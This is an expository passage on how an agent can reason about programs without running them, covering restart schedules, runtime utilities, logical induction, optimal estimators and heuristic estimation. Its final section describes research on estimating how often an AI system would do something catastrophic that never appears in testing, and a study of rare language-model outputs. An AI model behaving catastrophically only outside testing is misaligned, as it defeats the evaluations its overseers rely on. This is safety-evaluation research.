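A deterministic program makes no random choices, so restarting it on the same input repeats the same steps and wastes the work already done. In the last column, the universal sequence takes 11 times as long as letting the program run. Scaman designed a randomised schedule that takes at most 23 times as long as any deterministic program, however long the program runs. The universal sequence has no such limit. It can take about 25 times as long for a program of just over 2,048 steps, and it takes at least 23 times as long for every program of more than about 2.1 million steps.

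An agent with a deterministic program should therefore pause it instead of restarting it. Designers can add randomness, for example to the order in which a search tries its options, so that a restarted run might finish sooner.

### When restarts are worthwhile

Restarts help if, at some point in a run, the expected time remaining is longer than the expected time for a fresh run. In the example, a run that hasn't finished after one step needs another 999, while a fresh run averages 900.

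*Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) gives a quick test. If the median running time is less than half the average, restarts help, because an agent that restarts each run that reaches the median takes at most twice the median on average. The test can miss cases where restarts help, as it does in the example, where the median is 1,000 steps and the average is 900. The same reasoning works for any share p of runs. If Q(p) is the time within which a share p finish, restarts help whenever Q(p)/p is below the average. In the example, 10% of runs finish in one step, so Q(p)/p is 1/0.1 = 10, which is below 900.

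Restarts help most when running times are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very long run shrinks more slowly than exponentially. If the times have an exponential distribution, the expected time remaining never changes, so restarts make no difference. If they are spread evenly over some range, restarts do harm. Lorenz also studies the log-normal distribution, which fits the running times of many search programs. In this distribution, the logarithm of the running time follows a bell curve. Restarts always help here in theory, but the gain is marginal until the standard deviation of the logarithm is above about 0.8.

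*Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* (Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) tested restarts on programs that plan a robot's movements by trying random ones. An unlucky early choice can leave such a program searching in the wrong place for a long time. In the first test, a simulated block had to turn the right way to fit through a hole in a wall. Twelve copies of the planner running side by side took 117 seconds on average to find a path, but only 15 seconds when they were restarted according to the universal sequence.

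On a harder task, a robot arm had to reach between objects on a shelf. With one copy running at a time and a limit of 3,000 seconds, the plain planner succeeded in 7 of 100 attempts and the universal sequence in 37. A version that later resumed some of the stopped runs succeeded in 45.

Not knowing the best cap added only about 10 seconds on this task. With 96 copies, the average time was 48 seconds using the best fixed cap tested, 3 seconds. It was 58 seconds using the universal sequence and 155 seconds without restarts.

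Restarts slowed the planner in a maze, where its running times varied little and it had almost no chance of finishing within a few seconds. Twelve copies took 125 seconds on average without restarts and 319 seconds with the universal sequence. Amato and colleagues recommend letting one copy run without interruption while the others restart. This divides the agent's time between restarting and not restarting, which protects it if it has misjudged how much the running times vary.

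### What a finished run is worth

So far the best cap has been the one that minimises average running time. But a few extremely long runs can dominate that average, even if the agent would never wait for them to finish. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) gives an example with 100 problems. Program A solves 99 of them in a second each and has not solved the last after ten days. Program B works on each for ten days and solves none. Most people would choose A, but its average running time could be longer than B's if it needs a century to solve the last problem.

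Six assumptions describe how a reasonable person compares programs. Four are close to the standard assumptions behind expected utility, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The other two are that faster is at least as good as slower, and that finishing before the deadline is better than not finishing. Together, the six imply that the person ranks programs by their average utility, for some utility function that never rises as running time increases.

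The utility of finishing at time t, when the deadline is κ, is the probability p at which the person would be equally happy with finishing at t or taking a gamble. The gamble gives the answer immediately with probability p and otherwise uses all the time until κ without producing an answer.

Suppose the agent cares only about having the answer by the deadline, but doesn't know when the deadline will be. Finishing at time t is then worth the probability that the deadline is later than t:

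u(t) = P(deadline > t).

A sharp but uncertain deadline therefore makes utility decline gradually. If the agent knows only a few facts about the deadline, Graham and colleagues recommend using the probability distribution that assumes the least beyond those facts, which they define as the one with the highest entropy.

| What the agent knows about the deadline | Utility of finishing at time t |
|---|---|
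| It is no later than κ₀ | 1 − t/κ₀, or 0 after κ₀ |
| It is κ₀ on average | e^(−t/κ₀) |
| It is later than κ₀, and its expected order of magnitude is known | 1 up to κ₀, then (κ₀/t)^α |

In the last row, α is smaller if the agent expects the deadline to be much later than κ₀.

The best choice of program can depend on the deadline. Suppose one program takes 1 second with probability 0.9 and 1,000 seconds otherwise, for an average of about 101 seconds, while another always takes 50 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to be at any time in the next minute, the first program has a utility of 0.89 and the second 0.17. If the deadline is 10,000 seconds away on average and the second row of the table applies, the first has a utility of 0.990 and the second 0.995, so the second is slightly better.

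A program chosen for the wrong utility can perform much worse than the best one available. Graham and colleagues compared 972 versions of a program that solves logic problems and found the best version for each of four utilities. In the worst case, the best version for one utility achieved only 63% of what was possible under another. For some other pairs of utilities, the loss was well under 1%.

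If utility falls towards zero as running time increases, the agent can also choose a cap late enough that any run finishing after it would have little utility. Suppose that finishing in 60 seconds has a utility of 0.5, and that the utility halves each time the running time doubles after that. By their theorem, 541 runs, each capped at 600 seconds, are enough to estimate a program's average utility to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, even if its average running time is infinite.

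### Short caps first

The same authors then used these utilities to choose among many programs. In Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023), in *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, the candidates are versions of one program with different settings, and the agent wants the version with the highest average utility on a certain kind of problem. If it gave every candidate a long cap from the start, the slow ones would use most of the budget. Their method, Utilitarian Procrastination or UP, puts off long runs for as long as possible:

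1. Give every candidate a cap of 1 second.
2. Add a problem to the sample and run each remaining candidate on it.
3. Calculate upper and lower limits on each candidate's average utility.
4. Discard any candidate whose upper limit is below another's lower limit.
5. Double a candidate's cap if its unfinished runs now cause more uncertainty than the small size of the sample.
6. Repeat from step 2, and when time runs out, choose the candidate with the highest lower limit.

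Step 5 works because an unfinished run is worth between zero and u(κ), where κ is now the candidate's cap. The uncertainty from capping is therefore u(κ) times the share of runs that didn't finish. In the last example, utility falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 over the first minute, so finishing in 8 seconds is worth 0.93. If half the runs hit an 8-second cap, the uncertainty is 0.47, and a longer cap could reduce it a lot. At 512 seconds the utility is 0.06. If 10% of runs are still unfinished then, the uncertainty is 0.006, and the agent has little reason to raise the cap further.

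Doubling the cap is efficient here, although it worked badly for restarts. The agent wants to know how a particular candidate performs on a particular problem, rather than to get a luckier run. If it starts again each time the cap doubles, the earlier attempts take less time in total than the final cap.

Graham and colleagues prove that, with high probability, UP eventually finds the best candidate and can at any stage bound how far its current choice might be from the best. The number of runs is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum any method would need in the worst case. Even with 10,000 problems, though, UP can guarantee only that its choice among 100 candidates is within 0.14 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 90% confidence.

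Tests compared UP with a simple method that uses the same cap and number of runs for every candidate. The tests used running times for a logic solver and for a commercial optimisation program on two kinds of problem. The simple method was hard to beat when its cap was well chosen, but UP could be much faster when that cap was ten times too long. UP is therefore most useful to an agent that doesn't already know a good cap.

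UP keeps running a weak candidate until another is provably better. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration for Infinite Parameter Spaces* (Graham and Leyton-Brown, 2024) describes a successor that always runs the candidate with the highest upper limit on its utility. A weak candidate gets no more runs once its upper limit falls below the best candidate's true utility, because the best candidate's upper limit stays above that utility as long as the statistical limits hold. In tests on the same data, the successor often reached the same guarantee in a tenth of the time UP needed. It was also consistently faster than the simple method, even when the simple method had a good cap.

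The full method, COUP, can handle infinitely many candidates, such as when a setting can be any number in a range. It draws some candidates at random and adds more as it goes. Its guarantee excludes a small share of the very best candidates, since the agent may never draw one of them. To have a 99% chance of meeting its guarantees throughout the search with the top 5% excluded, COUP starts with 116 candidates. Later phases can exclude a smaller share and estimate each candidate more accurately.

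Graham and Leyton-Brown found that COUP took only slightly longer than the version for a fixed list when both had the same candidates. On one dataset, Hyperband, a rival method, found a good candidate sooner but did not reach the best one, while COUP kept improving. The evidence is limited because two of the three datasets contain predicted running times instead of measured ones.

These methods also need a lot of computation before the agent chooses a program. Estimating one program with 541 runs of up to 600 seconds could take almost four days. An agent that expects thousands of similar sub-questions can recover that time by answering each one faster, but an agent with only one sub-question would do better to set a rough cap and start.

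## How can an agent hold sound probabilities about programs it has not run?

The coin-toss model of Antihydra and the one-in-691 figure for large primes both came from people who had studied those problems. Nobody has done that work for most programs. An agent that meets many kinds of program needs a general method that gives a probability to any statement about any program and improves it as the agent thinks for longer. It also needs a standard for judging these probabilities, because a single program's output is fixed and there is no frequency to compare the probability against.

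### Why no program can compute coherent probabilities

The usual standard, coherence, requires that if a program finishes, the probability that it returns yes must be either 0 or 1. An argument much like Turing's shows that no program can calculate coherent probabilities for every sentence.

Suppose a program C could calculate a coherent probability for any sentence to within 1/4. Then one could write a program D that runs C on the sentence "D returns yes", and returns no if C's result is above 1/2 and yes otherwise. D always finishes, so the sentence's coherent probability is 1 if D returns yes and 0 if D returns no. But C gave at most 1/2 in the first case and more than 1/2 in the second. Its error is at least 1/2 either way, so C cannot exist.

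A program can still assign each sentence a value and revise it in stages, so that the values converge to coherent probabilities. Abram Demski described such a method in 2012. But as Garrabrant and colleagues pointed out in *Inductive Coherence*, convergence doesn't constrain the values at any particular stage. The method could give "this program returns yes" a probability of 0.9 for a thousand stages and switch to 0 once it has finished running the program. Its values would be sensible only after the run, when the agent no longer needs an estimate. Requiring a probability of 1 by stage n for every theorem with a proof of up to n characters doesn't help, because the shortest proof of a slow program's output may be nearly as long as the run.

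An agent can reasonably want its probabilities to reflect patterns across many programs. Suppose a program f returns 0, returns 1 or runs forever, depending on its input. The sentences "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" can't both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even before the agent runs f on n. Garrabrant and colleagues based a standard called inductive coherence on relations of this kind. Logical induction, which followed in the same year, implies inductive coherence and much more.

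### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market:

- A share in a sentence φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false.
- The price of that share on day n, written P_n(φ), is the agent's probability for φ on that day.
- A slow process proves theorems. By day n it might have found, for example, every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
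- A trader is a program that places orders to buy and sell shares each day. It has to write its orders for day n in a time polynomial in n, which means at most about n^c steps for some fixed c. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices.
- The agent accepts every order at its own prices.

Many shares will not pay out for a long time, if ever, so the definition uses "plausible worlds" to value a trader's holdings in the meantime. These are all the ways of labelling sentences true or false that follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agree with the theorems proved so far.

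Suppose the slow process has proved "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately. A trader has bought ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30, for a total of 5. In every plausible world, at least one of the sentences is true, so the shares are worth at least 10. The trader has gained at least 5 without knowing which sentence is true.

Let T_i be the trader's order on day i, including the money it pays or receives, and let W(T_i) be the value of that order in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

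{ W(T_1) + … + W(T_n) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not above. In other words, its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. The market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

For example, an agent that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever would fail. A trader could buy one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 10, the trader would have risked at most 5 and would gain 0.5 every day after that.

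This test is a weaker form of the one Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to defend the laws of probability. They showed that anyone who breaks those laws will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem the agent doesn't can also construct such a set, so only an agent that knows every theorem is safe. Logical induction protects the agent only against bettors with limited computing time and limited losses, and a program can achieve that.

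### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists by constructing one. Each day the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that includes every polynomial-time trader.
2. It gives each trader every possible whole-number budget b, and scales down any order that could lose more than b in a plausible world.
3. It combines the results into one large trader, in which trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b).
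4. It searches for prices at which the large trader's order gains at most 2^(−n) in any world.

Because the large trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which it buys only shares that cost 1 and sells only shares that cost 0. Neither kind of trade can make a profit. The algorithm only needs to get close to those prices.

The large trader's total gain always stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and the weighted losses of its members never total more than 2. Trader k with budget b can therefore gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b). This bound is finite for every trader, so none of them exploits the market.

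The limit is very high, though. For the twentieth trader with a budget of 1, it is about 6.3 million. A trader with a 100-bit program might be around number 10^30 on the list, and its limit would have more than 10^29 digits.

### Patterns that prices pick up before the proofs arrive

Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be theorems that some program can write down in polynomial time. It only has to write them, not prove them. Then

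P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n grows.

Suppose a slow program g returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but nobody can prove this in general. Each sentence "g(n) returns 0, 1 or 2" is short, and running g on n would prove it. If that run takes 2^n days, the proof for n = 100 arrives after about 10^30 days. Yet for all large enough n, the market gives the nth sentence a probability close to 1 by day n.

To see why, suppose the price on day n was below 0.9 for infinitely many n. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, collect a profit of at least 0.1 and start again. It would never risk more than 1, and its gains would have no limit, so it would exploit the market. The same argument works for any price below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting new ones before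 checking them.

Prices also come to fit the relations between sentences while it is still unclear which of the sentences are true. By day n, for large n, the probabilities of "g(n) = 0", "g(n) = 1" and "g(n) = 2" add up to nearly 1. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven probabilities come to add up to about 3. If an error in one program always means that g returns 0, the probability that g returns 0 ends up at least as high as the probability of the error, minus a difference that shrinks to zero. This requires only that a polynomial-time program can list the relations.

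### Probabilities for the digits of π

Sometimes the only pattern to find is a frequency. One example is the series of sentences "digit number A(n) of π is a 7", where A(n) grows so fast that nobody could compute the digit by day n. A logical inductor gives these sentences probabilities that approach 10% if the digits look random to any polynomial-time method.

The theorem defines "look random" as follows. A selection rule gives each sentence φ_i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. A polynomial-time program writes the rule, which may also depend continuously on market prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such rule, the weighted share of true sentences,

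(sum of w_i over the true φ_i with i ≤ n) / (sum of all w_i with i ≤ n),

approaches p. The theorem states that P_n(φ_n) then approaches p as well. If the price of a 7 kept returning to 15%, a trader could sell a share each time and gain 0.05 on average. Once the slow process works out a particular digit, the price for that digit moves to 0 or 1.

This answers Savage's question about how to bet on a remote digit of π without computing it, but the answer depends on whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer knew of no result on this when they wrote *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023).

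An agent can't always judge its probabilities by its record, because the record can be terrible even when the probabilities are as good as possible. Among the sentences that a logical inductor prices near 80%, the share that are true approaches 80% if it converges, but it may not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. The sentences in each group are all true if a certain remote digit of π is even and all false if it is odd. The right probability for each sentence is 50%. But after four groups, 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences belong to the last one, so at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true or at least 90% are false. The same could happen to an agent that estimates the outputs of a thousand programs that all rely on one untested routine.

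### Programs that halt, and programs that don't

Three theorems deal with halting. In each, a polynomial-time program lists programs and their inputs, and on day n the market assigns a probability to a claim about whether the nth program halts on its input.

- If every program on the list halts, the probability of "it halts" approaches 1, however long the programs run.
- If every program on the list provably never halts, that probability approaches 0.
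- If no program on the list halts, whether or not anyone can prove it, the probability of "it halts within f(n) steps" approaches 0, for any computable function f.

The third theorem is the most useful to an agent that has to choose a cap. The function f can grow so fast that f(n) steps would take longer than the age of the universe. The agent then has good reason not to wait, even if there is no proof that the program runs forever. But if the axioms can't settle whether a program halts, the agent can't become certain either way, because its probability that the program eventually halts will converge to a number strictly between 0 and 1.

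A program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis provably never halts. In 2016, *Logical Induction* treated the hypothesis as a conjecture with strong evidence but no proof. Rubinstein reports that Alpöge and Claude have since proved it.

These theorems apply to lists on which all the programs behave alike, so they are consistent with the result of Bienvenu and colleagues that every algorithm's error rate on random programs stays above some positive level. A list of all programs in order of length mixes programs that halt with programs that don't, and no algorithm can fully separate them. The agent can't always use the frequency of halting as its probability either, because the share of programs that halt does not converge on the machines that Bienvenu and colleagues studied.

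### What logical induction does not provide

All of these theorems describe what happens eventually. A logical inductor with every price set to zero for the first trillion days would still be a logical inductor, because changing the prices on a finite number of days does not affect whether it meets the criterion. So the fact that an agent's probabilities come from a logical inductor is no reason to trust today's values.

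An agent can't calculate how long it would need to wait, either. Suppose a computable function f gave, for every theorem φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. The agent could then find out whether any sentence φ is a theorem by looking for a proof while watching the price. If the price was ever 1 − ε or lower after day f(φ, ε), φ could not be a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of a sentence with no proof converges to something below 1, so either the proof search or the price would always settle the question eventually. But no algorithm can do this for every sentence, for much the same reason that none can decide which programs halt, so f cannot exist.

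The construction does limit how many mistakes the market can make. The trader that buys theorems below 0.9 gains at least 0.1 each time. If it is twentieth on the list, it can gain at most 6.3 million, so it can make at most about 63 million such purchases. But it has to wait for a proof before each new purchase, so this limits the number of purchases, not the number of days.

The algorithm also takes far too long to run. Suppose the traders' orders on one day involve fifty sentences, and the algorithm tries prices in steps of 0.01. It would have about 10^100 lists of prices to search, and for each list it might have to check 10^15 combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory does not establish an upper limit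 on what a bounded reasoner can do or give a usable estimate of how much computation a given task needs.

Logical induction has no rule for directing effort, which is its most serious gap for an agent deciding whether to run a program. The algorithm can't concentrate on one question or decide to stop estimating and run the program. In the earlier bet, which was worth accepting above a probability of 2/3, an agent that assigned a probability of 0.7 should accept if it had to act now. The value of more thought depends on how likely that probability is to fall below 2/3 later. The current probability alone can't show this, because in the limit it already matches the average probability that the logical inductor expects to assign later. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could allocate effort and consult a logical inductor about which facts are related, but they call the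 idea speculative.

### The best estimate a fast program can give

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, studies a narrower problem. The agent wants the most accurate probabilities that a fast program can produce for a single predicate whose inputs come from a known distribution.

In Kosoy's example, a car has the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers you odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. You can't test it for primality in your head, but you can see that it is odd and that neither 3 nor 5 divides it. About one in 15.8 numbers of this size is prime, and ruling out 2, 3 and 5 multiplies the chance by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, to about 24%. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) If you stake 1, your expected profit is about 1.6, so you accept the bet, but you lose because 7614829 is 271 × 28099.

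The estimate was still a good one for somebody limited to mental arithmetic. To say what "good" means, Kosoy averages over many inputs. Let L(x) be 1 if the predicate returns yes on x and 0 if it returns no, and let k measure the size of the problem. An estimator P(k, x) that runs in a time polynomial in k is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

E[(P(k, x) − L(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − L(x))²] + ε(k),

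where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other such power. Squared error suits this purpose because it rewards accurate probabilities. If 24% of similar numbers are prime, the constant estimate with the lowest average error is 0.24.

Cryptography illustrates the definition better than primality does. Exact primality tests run in polynomial time, so the optimal estimator for primality returns 0 or 1. A one-way function, however, is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Suppose an agent sees only the function's output and has to estimate a "hard-core" bit of the secret input, which is a bit that no fast program can guess noticeably better than chance. If no two inputs share an output, the output completely determines the bit, yet the optimal estimate is always 1/2.

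To prove this, suppose the average squared error of Q were δ below 1/4, which is the error of always estimating 1/2. Write Q as 1/2 + d, and let s be 1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The squared error of Q is then 1/4 − ds + d², so the average of ds must be at least δ. An agent that guessed "1" with probability Q would be right with probability 1/2 + ds, which averages at least 1/2 + δ. No fast program can beat chance noticeably, so δ must be negligible. The example assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved.

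Kosoy shows that, under suitable conditions, optimal estimates behave like ordinary probabilities. Estimates for mutually exclusive events can be added to estimate the probability that one of them occurs. Among inputs with estimates between 0.2 and 0.3, for example, the share of yes answers approaches that range. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem give nearly the same values on average, so a polynomial-time agent has essentially one right set of probabilities.

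Kosoy also gives a way to build an estimator when the agent can quickly generate practice questions along with their answers, or at least unbiased estimates of the answers. The hard-core bit is such a problem, because the agent can pick an input and calculate both the output and the bit. The estimator runs every program of up to l bits for a limited time on l⁴ practice questions, then answers the real question with the program that had the lowest squared error in practice. The result is optimal in a somewhat looser sense than the definition above. With l = 20, the agent would run about 2.1 million programs on 160,000 practice questions each, for a total of 3.4 × 10^11 runs. Like Levin's search, this is efficient only if a very short program can solve the problem.

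Some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose there is only one question for each size k, such as whether the kth program in a list halts within 2^k steps when its input is the number k. Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator must also do as well as estimators that get a fixed number of extra bits of information at each size. One bit is enough to hold the answer, so an optimal estimator would have to be right about every large k, which no polynomial-time program can be. For questions like this, an agent may have to base its estimate on the program's structure.

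### Judging methods by what they promise and deliver

Oesterheld and colleagues set a standard for decisions instead of probabilities. Their agent repeatedly chooses among options with rewards between 0 and 1. In one example, the first option gives a reward equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, and the second gives a certain reward of 0.6. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, the second option is the sensible choice.

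In every round, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It rejects a hypothesis for good reason. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. The running total of reward minus promise over those tests must fall towards minus infinity.

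Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward equal to a new remote binary digit of π and a guaranteed payment, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly that amount. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the digit pays 0.5 on average, which is more than the promise, so the agent's estimates must eventually reach at least 0.49. The same argument applies to 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5.

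The estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 when the payment is 0.3, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6, for an average of 0.55. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, it must also earn 0.55 on average. It can do so only by taking the digit when the payment is 0.3 and the payment when it is 0.6, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Always taking the payment would earn 0.45, and always taking the digit would earn 0.5.

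To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's option and keeps the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses its wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that it can bid again later. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the sum of all allowances. In this version, that limits the average overestimate per round to at most about 0.012 after 1,000 rounds and 0.00002 after a million.

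Good hypotheses far down the list take a very long time to win an auction. Suppose the first hypothesis reliably promises and delivers 0.5, and the hundredth would deliver 0.6. The hundredth can't win until its allowances add up to more than 0.5, which takes about 10^2,171 rounds. Other allowance rules could shorten the wait, but the theory guarantees good behaviour only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, the agent needs more computing time than the limit set for the hypotheses it tests, though the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes.

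This approach, unlike logical induction, can handle the choice between computing and estimating if the designer makes each an option. In the earlier bet, where exact evaluation costs 3, accepting without computing is worth 1 on average, computing the answer is worth 4, and using the estimator is worth 4.7. Suppose we rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, the agent faces a long series of such bets, and the estimator's results look random to it. One of the paper's theorems then implies that the agent will eventually average at least 4.7 per bet in the original units, without ever calculating the value of a computation.

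That guarantee depends on repetition, because an agent that meets a program only once has no series of rewards to learn from. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify how an agent should best use, say, ten hours of computing on any problem it might meet, or at what odds it should bet on a single conjecture.

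## Can analysing a program beat running it on samples?

An agent that meets a program only once can still read its code. Suppose it wants to know how often a predicate returns yes on random inputs. It can run the predicate on a sample of inputs, or study how the predicate works and calculate an estimate. Sampling requires no understanding of the program, but it is unreliable for rare events.

### How many runs a rare event takes

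If a predicate returns yes on one input in a million, a million random inputs will produce one yes on average, and there is a 37% chance that they will produce none. An agent that has seen no yes in N runs can only rule out the higher frequencies. If the true frequency is p, the chance of N runs without a yes is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np). This falls to 5% when N is about 3/p, so the agent needs three million clean runs to conclude with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million. (Hoeffding's bound would require 1.5 trillion.)

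Measuring p takes even more runs than bounding it. After N runs, the typical relative error is about 1/√(Np), so if p is one in a million, an agent needs about 100 million runs to measure it to within 10%.

### Independent until shown otherwise

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a general way to estimate such quantities by reasoning. They define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Its main rule is to treat two quantities as independent until an argument shows that they are related. For the average of a product, this means

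E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y].

Mathematicians already reason this way when they estimate how often x and x + 2 are both prime. Near 10^300, about one number in 691 is prime, so if the two events were independent, both would happen for about one x in 477,000. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Correcting for this and for other divisors raises the estimate by about 30%, to one in 361,000.

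The same rule gives one in 477,000 for "x and x + 1 are both prime", which is badly wrong because one of the two numbers is always even. The estimator can't detect in advance that it is missing such an argument. Its probabilities account for random variation, but not for the possibility that someone will point out a connection it left out.

Finding the connection may take deep mathematics. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence predicts about three solutions in positive whole numbers up to a million, and infinitely many in all, but there are none. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

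### Passing means and covariances through a program

The smallest example is the predicate "x and not x", where x is a random bit. Each half is true with probability 1/2, so multiplying the probabilities gives a first estimate of 0.25. The estimator corrects this by adding the covariance of x and not-x, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The covariance is −0.25, so the corrected estimate is 0, the right answer.

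Christiano and colleagues also give a circuit, a fixed sequence of simple operations, with three random input bits. Its last step returns 1 if exactly one of two earlier values, A and B, is 1. Each of them is 1 with probability 3/8, so the presumption of independence gives a 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or 47%, chance that the circuit returns 1. But A and B share an input bit, and both are 1 for 2/8 of the possible inputs, not the 9/64 expected under independence. Correcting for this gives the exact probability, 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 2/8 = 2/8.

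In a longer program, the estimator works through the steps in order and calculates a mean for each. When it adds two values, it adds their means. When it multiplies them, it multiplies their means and adds their covariance. Both rules are exact if the means and covariances are right, but the estimator also needs the covariance of each new value with the others. For a product x_i x_j and another value x_k, it uses

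Cov(x_i x_j, x_k) ≈ E[x_i] Cov(x_j, x_k) + E[x_j] Cov(x_i, x_k).

This would be exact if the three values followed a joint bell curve, but in general it leaves out a three-way term.

Suppose a program takes a random number z from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and calculates z⁶ in three multiplications.

| Step | Estimate from means only | Estimate from means and covariances | True average |
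|---|---|---|---|
| y = z × z | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| w = y × y | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| v = w × y | 0 | 7 | 15 |

The estimate goes wrong at the last step, where the formula gives 4 for the covariance of w and y instead of the correct 12. The missing 8 is the three-way term, which statisticians call a cumulant. A cumulant of several values measures the part of their relationship that smaller groups of them don't explain.

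The estimator can track more cumulants, but their number grows quickly. A program with 1,000 steps has 1,000 means, about 500,000 variances and covariances, and 167 million three-way cumulants. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat an argument as a list of the cumulants worth tracking, and set the rest to zero. The amount of computation then depends on the length of the list, and the agent can stop adding to it at any time.

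### What a good estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- If the estimator sees a proof that a quantity is at least zero, its estimate is at least zero, whatever other arguments it sees.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
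- Without a reason to think that two quantities are related, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Tracking cumulants satisfies every one except respect for proofs. For example, let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the estimator has computed that Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9 but hasn't computed Cov(X, Z). If it sets the missing covariance to zero, its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, even though the average of a square can't be negative.

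Replacing −1.2 with 0 would break the rule about sums, because the estimates of the separate terms would still add up to −1.2. A better fix is to guess 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance, which makes the estimate 0.42. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably the right guess, but they don't know how to make similar guesses for higher cumulants without exponentially more computation.

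A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and an estimator starts with 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1, but if B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1 and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. So no estimator can be guaranteed to improve with every valid argument. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a more modest requirement instead, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

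Logical inductors can eventually learn to trust this kind of argument from its track record, but a heuristic estimator should identify a good argument the first time it receives one.

### Rare outputs of language models

Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in testing. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried a small version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random text of eight types, such as Python code or Spanish words, to three language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token next.

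To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, of each type. They then picked 256 tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually miss any given one of these tokens. The measured frequencies are rough at the bottom of the range, where 4.3 billion runs contain only about four examples.

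Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to cause the event and then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose an output appears exactly when two particular words are in the input, each with probability 1/1,000. If the agent includes each word half the time instead, the output appears in a quarter of the runs. Each of those runs has a weight of (1/500)², or 4 in a million, so the average is one in a million, which is the true probability. One method adjusted the probability of each input token separately. The other changed the input one token at a time, favouring changes that raised the target token's score.

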